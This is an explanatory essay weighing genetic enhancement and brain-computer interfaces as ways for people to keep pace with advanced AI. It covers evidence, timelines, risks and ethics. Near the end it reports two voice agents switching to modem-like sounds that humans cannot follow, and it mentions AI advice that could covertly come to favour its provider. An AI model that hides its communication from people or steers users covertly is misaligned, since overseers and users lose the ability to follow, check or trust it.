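In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said that clinics shouldn't offer polygenic screening, because there isn't enough evidence that it is safe and effective. In September 2026 an advertising industry watchdog found that Nucleus hadn't shown it could identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ, and recommended that the company change or drop some of its claims. Nucleus said it would appeal. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) describes scientists as divided.

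Even if the company is right, the effect on a whole country would be small. About 2.6% of American babies come from IVF. If embryo selection raised the IQ of all these babies by seven points, the average for their generation would rise by about 0.18 points. By comparison, average scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century without any genetic selection, according to *SRG 4*, a set of reading notes on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

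The effect would be larger on the number of exceptionally able people, who matter most for the argument about research. A seven-point gain makes an IQ above 145 about four times as likely. If 2.6% of babies had that advantage, their generation would have about 8% more people above 145. That could help a small field such as AI safety research, but it would hardly change the abilities of a parliament.

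### Repeated selection and gene editing

Shulman and Bostrom also described a much more powerful method, iterated embryo selection. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm within about six months, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might raise IQ by as much as 65 points. The main obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. The genetic scores used to choose embryos might also fail for people so different from anyone in the data used to create the scores.

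Editing would change an embryo's genes instead of choosing among embryos. Gwern explains in *Embryo Editing* that parents would need only one embryo, whereas those who rely on selection lose much of the benefit if the best embryo doesn't implant. In *How to Make Superbabies*, the pseudonymous writers GeneSmith and kman claim that 300 edits, guided by a million people's genomes and IQ scores, could give someone a greater genetic predisposition to genius than anyone who has ever lived.

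No experiment has measured the effect of gene editing on human intelligence. The first known children from edited embryos were born in China in 2018 and 2019, after He Jiankui altered one gene to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison. In 2020, Zuccaro and colleagues cut a single gene in human embryos and found that about half of the breaks stayed unrepaired, which could cause the embryos to lose part or all of the chromosome. Newer tools can change a gene without cutting both strands of DNA, but researchers would still need to know which variants cause higher intelligence. Many variants in a polygenic score are only located near the ones that cause the difference.

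Editing genes in adults' brains would avoid the wait for children to grow up. GeneSmith and kman proposed this in the LessWrong post *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*. This method has no measured effect either. In 2025, American doctors treated a baby's rare liver disease by correcting one gene, but the liver is relatively easy to reach. Raising intelligence would require hundreds of edits in billions of brain cells, and many of the gene variants involved may matter only while the brain is developing.

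### Drugs, iodine and schooling

Stimulant drugs work immediately but improve cognition only slightly. Roberts and colleagues pooled many trials in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (2020) and found that methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance by about 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12, while amphetamine had no clear effect. On an IQ scale, 0.21 standard deviations would be about three points, though most of the trials measured memory or attention rather than IQ.

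Stimulants may not help with difficult decisions. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people a puzzle in which they had to fit the most valuable set of items into a knapsack. People who had taken a stimulant worked harder but made worse choices.

The largest measured IQ gain from a biological intervention came from adding iodine to table salt. American companies began doing this in 1924 because iodine deficiency can damage a child's brain before birth. Feyrer, Politi and Weil estimated in 2017 that it raised IQ by about 15 points in the quarter of the population with the least iodine. Countries that already have enough iodine can't repeat this gain, but others still could.

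Schooling also raises IQ. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), a meta-analysis by Ritchie and Tucker-Drob covering more than 600,000 people, found a gain of one to five points for each extra year. Some of the studies compared people before and after governments raised the school leaving age, so the result isn't just due to cleverer students staying longer. It is less clear whether schooling improves general intelligence or a set of particular skills.

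Two extra years of school may therefore raise IQ as much as choosing the best of ten embryos, and the results arrive much sooner. A student who stays in school until turning 18 in 2027 will be 25 in 2034.

### Waiting for children to grow up

A child from an embryo chosen early in 2027 will turn 25 in 2052. Hawking allowed only 18 years, but few people do important research or run a public agency at 18. The table shows how old the child would be when AI reached the milestones that different forecasters describe:

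| Forecast | Year | Child's age | Slowdown needed for the child to reach 25 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel: AI matches the best experts in every field | 2030 | 3 | 22 years |
| Erdil: full automation (median) | 2040 | 13 | 12 years |
| Superforecasters: AI beats most professionals (median) | 2047 | 20 | 5 years |
| Experts: AI beats most professionals (median) | 2050 | 23 | 2 years |

All four dates come before 2052. But a median date is as likely to be too early as too late, so if the expert panel is right, the child has nearly a 50% chance of being ready in time to do research. Reaching a position of power takes longer. Members of the US House of Representatives are in their late fifties on average, an age the child would reach in the 2080s.

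*New cause area human intelligence amplification* argues that developing genetic enhancement ten years sooner would considerably reduce the risk from AI if dangerous AI is 40 or 50 years away. A commenter on the post notes that enhanced children would come too late if AI matched humans within 15 years. Both are right about their own scenario, so the case for genetic enhancement depends heavily on how likely the slower scenario is.

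Better technology can't remove the delay, because even a perfect editing method would produce a baby who still has to grow up. The delay also makes the methods slow to improve. Benson-Tilsen, who favours genetic methods, concedes in *SFF's HSEE grant round* that they help only future children and are harder to refine by trial and error than engineering approaches.

A long slowdown in AI development could give genetic enhancement time to help. A 60-day waiting period would be too short, since Gould and Bostock estimate that it would delay superintelligence by only about four months. But if countries agreed to stop AI development for 30 years, children from embryos chosen in 2027 could spend several years working on AI safety before it resumed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an international ban on superintelligent AI, has argued for using the time to make people smarter.

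This plan requires today's governments to enforce a slowdown for decades without any help from enhanced people. Institutions that could do that would already have done one of the hardest things that controlling AI requires. Genetic enhancement could then help solve the remaining technical problems, but it can't produce the political agreement needed for the slowdown.

### Safety, consent and inequality

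Selecting embryos for one trait can change others. Gusev calculates that choosing the best of ten embryos for educational attainment could raise a child's risk of bipolar disorder by about 40%. Since the disorder affects only one or two people in a hundred, that is fewer than one extra case per hundred children. Parents could avoid embryos with high scores for the disorder by accepting a smaller gain in education, but they can't screen for side effects nobody has discovered.

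The scores may also become less accurate over time. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* points out that they are based on data from today's adults, and genes may have different effects on children who grow up in a different environment.

Another objection is that children can't consent. Supporters reply that no child consents to its genes or its schooling, and the philosopher Julian Savulescu has argued that parents ought to choose the child likely to have the best life. The objection is fairly weak against embryo selection, because choosing a different embryo would produce a different person. It is stronger against editing, which alters a particular child, may harm it, and passes the changes on to later generations.

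Social pressure could also make selection less voluntary than it looks. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, objects that screening companies push parents to make their children compete from the start of life. If every child gained seven points, none would have a better chance of getting into Harvard. Bostrom and Sandberg would answer that intelligence also has benefits, such as new medicines, that don't depend on being ahead of someone else. This is a good answer for society as a whole, but it doesn't remove the pressure on parents.

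Another danger of arguing that institutions need smarter citizens is coercion. Today's advocates want parents to choose freely whether to enhance their children, but a government that believed its safety depended on enhancement might not let them. Early twentieth-century eugenicists also treated other people's children as a means of improving society, and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people.

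Enhancement could also make societies more unequal. In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) writes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. In 2025 Nucleus charged about $6,000 for its embryo analysis and a rival, Herasight, as much as $50,000, on top of the cost of IVF. Nucleus tested its intelligence score on people of European ancestry, and such scores are usually less accurate for everyone else. Governments could pay for screening, as some already pay for IVF, but this wouldn't make the scores equally accurate for people of all ancestries. Public funding might also be unpopular. In the American survey *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, about 80% of people approved of screening embryos for cancer risk, but only about a third approved of it for behavioural traits.

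Regulators have had trouble keeping up with embryo selection too. Genomic Prediction at first refused to select for high intelligence, but its co-founder Stephen Hsu expected another company to do so if his didn't, according to *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction*. Nucleus and Herasight later did, and no US federal law stopped them. Britain lets clinics test embryos only for approved serious conditions, but The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some British patients were asking clinics for their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to Herasight in America.

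## Brain-computer interfaces and merging with AI

A brain-computer interface links the brain to a computer that reads signals from it or sends signals to it. An adult could start using one soon after surgery, whereas genetic enhancement helps only once a child has grown up. In 2001 Hawking suggested wiring computers to the brain so that the machines would remain tools. Several leaders of AI companies have since proposed a closer connection, which they call merging with AI.

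### The case for merging

Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, argues that typing and talking are too slow for communicating with computers, which exchange millions of bits per second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him as saying, "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." He wants an interface fast enough for people to become "symbiotic with AI".

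In a 2017 blog post, "The Merge", Sam Altman argued that two species will clash if both want to be dominant, so people and AI should form a single team. The Nation (2026) reports that he saw this as our best chance of surviving superintelligent AI. Altman thought the merge had already begun, because phones and social media influence so much of what people do and feel. He said it could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot.

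Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* applies the idea to society as a whole. It expresses doubt that people can keep their "collective grasp on the world" without new technologies, including an "accelerated fusion of man and machine".

People use the word "merging" for at least three different things:

- Faster input and output: an interface carries the same messages as a keyboard or a voice, but more quickly.
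- AI that extends thought: an AI system remembers, calculates and drafts as if it were part of the person's own mind. People already do some of this with a phone.
- Gradual replacement of the brain: artificial parts take over from neurons until little or no biology is left.

Serious trials of implants have tested only faster input and output. Nobody has come close to replacing a brain, which has about 86 billion neurons. At one neuron per second, replacing them all would take about 2,700 years. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045, according to Fortune (2026).

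### How an interface turns brain activity into movement or text

When paralysed people try to move, their brains usually still produce the right signals, but the signals don't reach the muscles. Surgeons can place electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, to pick up the electrical pulses of nearby neurons.

Many of these neurons fire fastest when the person intends to move in a particular direction. To control a cursor, a computer counts the pulses many times a second and estimates the intended velocity. A simple version of the calculation is

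**v** = *W***r** + **b**.

Here **v** is the cursor's velocity, **r** is a list of the neurons' firing rates, and *W* and **b** are numbers that the software learns while the person tries to follow a target on a screen. One neuron's firing rate predicts the velocity poorly, but the combined signals of a hundred or more neurons can move a cursor accurately.

To decode speech, the software estimates which sounds the person is trying to make. It then looks for the sentence with the highest value of

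P(signals | sentence) × P(sentence).

The first term measures how well the brain signals fit the sentence, and the second measures how likely anyone is to say it. If the signals fit "I ate a pear" and "I ate a bear" equally well, the software will choose "I ate a pear". Using the second term makes decoding far more accurate, but it also favours what people usually say over what this person may have meant.

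### What implants can do in late 2026

The best evidence on speech comes from Casey Harrell, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses people. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, gave him an implant that decodes the words he tries to say. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has used it independently every day for two years and works full time. The system speaks in a version of his own voice (Cassella, 2026, *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice*). He averaged about 56 words a minute. The 99% figure comes from tests with set sentences. In everyday use, he rated about 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct.

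In 2023, researchers at Stanford reached 62 words a minute with a similar implant, but got about one word in four wrong. Since then, accuracy has improved but speed has not. If errors are independent, the chance of getting a ten-word sentence completely right has risen from about 6% (0.76¹⁰) to 90% (0.99¹⁰). This is a big improvement for someone who can't speak, but people without a disability speak about three times as fast as Harrell's system.

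Companies are working on several other designs:

| Developer | Method | People | Main result | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Davis | Electrodes in the brain | Harrell | About 56 words a minute | Research study |
| Neuralink | Flexible threads in the brain | More than 30 | Cursor control at up to 9.5 bits per second (first user) | Approved to begin its pivotal trial |
| Paradromics | Electrodes in the brain | First participants in 2026 | Real-time speech and text | Early feasibility study |
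| Synchron | Electrodes in a blood vessel | At least ten | Simple commands, such as clicks | Early trials |
| Merge Labs | Molecules and ultrasound | – | – | Research |

In late November, American regulators allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial for people with ALS. A company needs this kind of study before it can apply to sell a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission to begin the trial isn't approval of the implant itself.

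Paradromics announced in September that its first participant had used her implant to answer open-ended questions and talk to her grandchildren on the phone. The company said in October that it was recruiting participants across the United States through three medical centres. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, raised about $250 million in January 2026, with OpenAI as its largest investor. Merge Labs hopes to avoid putting electrodes in the brain.

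Surgery is a major obstacle for healthy users. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon removed a piece of skull from Neuralink's first user, Noland Arbaugh, so that a robot could sew the threads into his brain. Many of the threads later pulled out. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* reports that Arbaugh still set his record of 9.51 bits per second with only 15% of the electrodes working, which shows that better software can get a lot out of a poor signal.

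Other risks include bleeding, infection and seizures. BrainGate, a long-running academic project, reported in 2023 on 14 people who had lived with implants for a combined 33 years. They had six serious device-related problems, none of which caused death or permanent disability. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if none of 30 people had a particular complication, its true rate could be as high as about 10%, since at that rate there would still be a 4% chance of seeing no cases (0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%). A paralysed person might accept such a risk to speak again, but a healthy civil servant probably shouldn't accept it to write emails faster.

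It is also unclear how long implants last. Paradromics has reported more than four years of stable recordings, but from two sheep.

### Ten bits per second

Musk's argument assumes that people think much faster than they can type or talk. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, dispute this. They estimate that human behaviour runs at only about 10 bits per second, while our senses take in about a billion.

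They count only differences that matter to the task. A typist who presses a key slightly harder doesn't change the text, so the extra force adds no information. English is also very predictable. After "the United States of Americ", the next letter tells the reader almost nothing. On average, each character carries only about one bit of information. An advanced typist who writes 120 words a minute, or two a second, therefore produces

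2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Zimmer (2024) cites a study of 168,000 volunteers who typed 51 words a minute on average, or about 4 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister found similar rates in tasks that depend little on finger speed. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One champion memorised the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister cites such results as evidence that our fingers and voices are not the main bottleneck.

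Ten bits per second is only a rough figure. Zheng and Meister's own list ranges from about 5 for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. They calculate about 13 for English narration, but also cite a study of 17 languages that found 39 for speech. Much of that difference probably comes from how well each method accounts for the predictability of language.

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) summarise a more basic objection by the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski. The limit seems to hold for deliberate thought, and Sauerbrei told Zimmer that the argument about conscious tasks was "pretty airtight". But the limit leaves out the unconscious control of movement, such as recovering from a stumble, and counting those signals would give a much higher rate. This matters for designing a robotic leg, but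 less for institutions, which depend on reading, discussion and deliberate choice.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that all these measurements come from people using their natural bodies. The measurements don't rule out a faster stream of inner thought, although nobody has measured one.

### What a perfect interface would gain

If an interface could transmit everything a person wanted to say, instantly and without mistakes, it would speed up their communication by a factor equal to their speed of thought divided by their current speed of communication.

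If the limit lies in thought, a reasonable assumption is that we can't compose sentences much faster than comfortable speech, about 160 words a minute. If the limit lies in the fingers and tongue, thought could be faster. The last column assumes 50 bits per second, the top of Zheng and Meister's list:

| Current method | Words per minute | Gain if the limit lies in thought | Gain if thought runs at 50 bits per second |
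|---|---|---|---|
| Average typing | 51 | 3.1 times | 11.8 times |
| Harrell's implant | 56 | 2.9 times | 10.7 times |
| Fast typing | 120 | 1.3 times | 5 times |
| Speaking | 160 | None | 3.8 times |

In the first case, an average typist could therefore get most of the benefit by dictating to a computer. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk could "just use a telephone". Even in the second case, people would communicate only about four times as fast as they speak. A chatbot that writes 50 words a second would still be about five times as fast, and its owner could run thousands of copies.

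The effect on a person's work would be smaller still. An official who spends a fifth of the day typing or dictating would get through the day's work at most 1.25 times as fast with a perfect interface (Amdahl's law). The interface wouldn't shorten meetings much either, since everyone else would still need time to understand what the official said.

Interface companies often advertise much higher rates. Paradromics' *Platform* says its technology has exceeded 200 bits per second. But that result came from a test in sheep, which measured how much information about sounds an implant could recover from the part of the brain that handles hearing. It doesn't show how much a person could express through the device.

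Jiang separates three quantities that people often confuse: how much data the electrodes can record, how much of that data software can interpret, and how much the user means to say. Adding electrodes directly increases the amount of data recorded, but has less and less effect on how much the user means to say.

Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, accepts that behaviour runs at 10 to 50 bits per second but still sees a need for fast implants. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle compares them to a speed camera, which needs a detailed photograph to read the few characters on a number plate. Angle also argues that people want to see their children's faces rather than hear a computer describe them, and to move their own limbs rather than give orders to a robot. These are good reasons to build implants for people with disabilities,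 but they don't show that implants would help healthy people keep up with AI.

### Screens, speech and learning

Nick Bostrom raised a similar doubt in *Superintelligence*. He thought healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant from devices outside the body, without the risks of surgery. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and much of the brain is devoted to interpreting that data. The slow part is understanding the information, so adding another input through an implant would not help much.

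So far, ordinary devices are hard to beat. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) tested an interface that needs no surgery. Mouse users reached about 5 to 6 bits per second, while interface users reached less than 0.5. Implants do much better, but Neuralink calculates its bit rate differently, so Arbaugh's 9.51 bits per second doesn't mean he was faster than a mouse user.

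An interface that could put knowledge directly into the brain would help institutions far more than faster typing would. With one, a new regulator could learn a technical field in an afternoon. Jiang explains why this wouldn't work for physical skills such as playing the piano, which depend on training a particular brain and pair of hands together. He leaves open whether it could work for facts and ideas, but no trial has come close to doing this.

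Another problem for direct communication between brains is that people store ideas differently. Xie and Alanwar cite research that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of words such as "penguin" among 100 people. Legislators already share a language, and they would still need one if their brains were linked.

Advocates' best reply is that an interface could pick up useful information that people would never bother to type. Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI in July 2026 to join Conduit, a company that wants to turn thoughts into text without surgery. *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) describes an imagined user looking at a confusing chart, and an AI agent that detects the user's confusion and relabels the chart. A few bits at the right moment can save a lot of work, since ten bits are enough to choose one of 1,024 options. But the user in this example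 benefits mainly from having a capable AI agent, and could have used a few words to ask it for clearer labels.

### Would merging keep people competitive?

A brain-computer interface would make people faster, but to compete they would also have to add something to what AI can do alone, and they could easily become the slow part of the process. If an AI system completes each step of a task in one second and its human partner needs ten seconds to approve it, the pair will take 11 times as long as the AI alone. A company would keep the human partner only if the approval improved the result, which it hardly does in chess, or if the law required it.

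AI systems can also communicate without adjusting to human speed. Xie and Alanwar describe an early 2025 demonstration in which two voice agents spoke English until each confirmed that the other was an AI. They then switched to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow. Zheng and Meister compare people in a world designed for such machines to snails crossing a highway.

Altman's argument about conflict doesn't depend on speed, but an interface wouldn't solve the problem of conflict either, because connecting a person to an AI system doesn't give them the same goals. If the system's goals are harmful, a closer connection could give it more influence over the person. Researchers would still have to make AI systems safe.

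Gradually replacing the brain would remove the slow biological part. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that even a successful merge would end our species. A supporter could answer that someone whose neurons were replaced one at a time might remain the same person, with the same memories and relationships, though philosophers disagree about this. Either way, the people who kept up with AI would no longer be biological humans.

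### How long it would take

Neuralink plans to follow participants in its pivotal trial for 24 months after surgery, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). If the last surgery were at the end of 2027, follow-up would finish at the end of 2029, around when Patel expects AI to match the best experts. Even then, the trial would have tested the implant only in people with ALS, for whom the benefits are much greater than for healthy users.

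Operating on a whole population would take far longer. The United States has roughly 3,500 practising neurosurgeons. If each did nothing but implant these devices, twice a day for 250 days a year, they could treat 1.75 million people a year. At that rate, operating on all 260 million adults in the country would take about 150 years. Ten thousand robots that could each carry out ten entire operations a day could finish in about ten years, but today's robots still need a surgeon to open the skull.

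A government could start by implanting brain-computer interfaces in a few thousand officials rather than everyone. But those officials would then have abilities that most voters lacked, and might find it harder to explain their decisions to the public.

Several companies hope to make surgery unnecessary. *The pieces are finally in place* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bridge Neurotech has raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes Subsense, whose users would inhale tiny particles through the nose. If one of these methods worked well, it could spread as quickly as headphones. None has yet matched implants, because the skull weakens and blurs the brain's signals. They also wouldn't help people keep up with AI if the limit is human thinking rather than the connection between brain and computer.

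### Privacy and control

An interface that records more brain activity also picks up more that its user doesn't want to say. Jiang notes that brain activity can reveal an emotion, a word the person considered and rejected, or an action the person decided not to take. The system therefore has to let users confirm what they mean, but each confirmation reduces the speed they hoped to gain.

Bashkansky's story shows how easily people might skip this step. The user leaves automatic sending on while making coffee and briefly thinks about lunch with a job candidate. The AI agent picks up the thought and starts preparing for the conversation. Bashkansky presents this as a convenience, but the same feature could pass on an official's confidential plan or private doubts about a colleague.

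Some governments have begun to legislate before brain-computer interfaces are common. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it, and Colorado extended its privacy law to neural data in 2024. These laws can limit how companies use the data, but they can't secure an implant against hackers.

Users would also depend on whoever maintained the device. Zheng and Meister describe blind patients who still have abandoned electronic implants in their eyes from companies that went out of business. With AI that extends thought, even a company still in business could cause trouble by changing the model overnight. Users might not notice that the advice they took for their own ideas had begun to favour the company.
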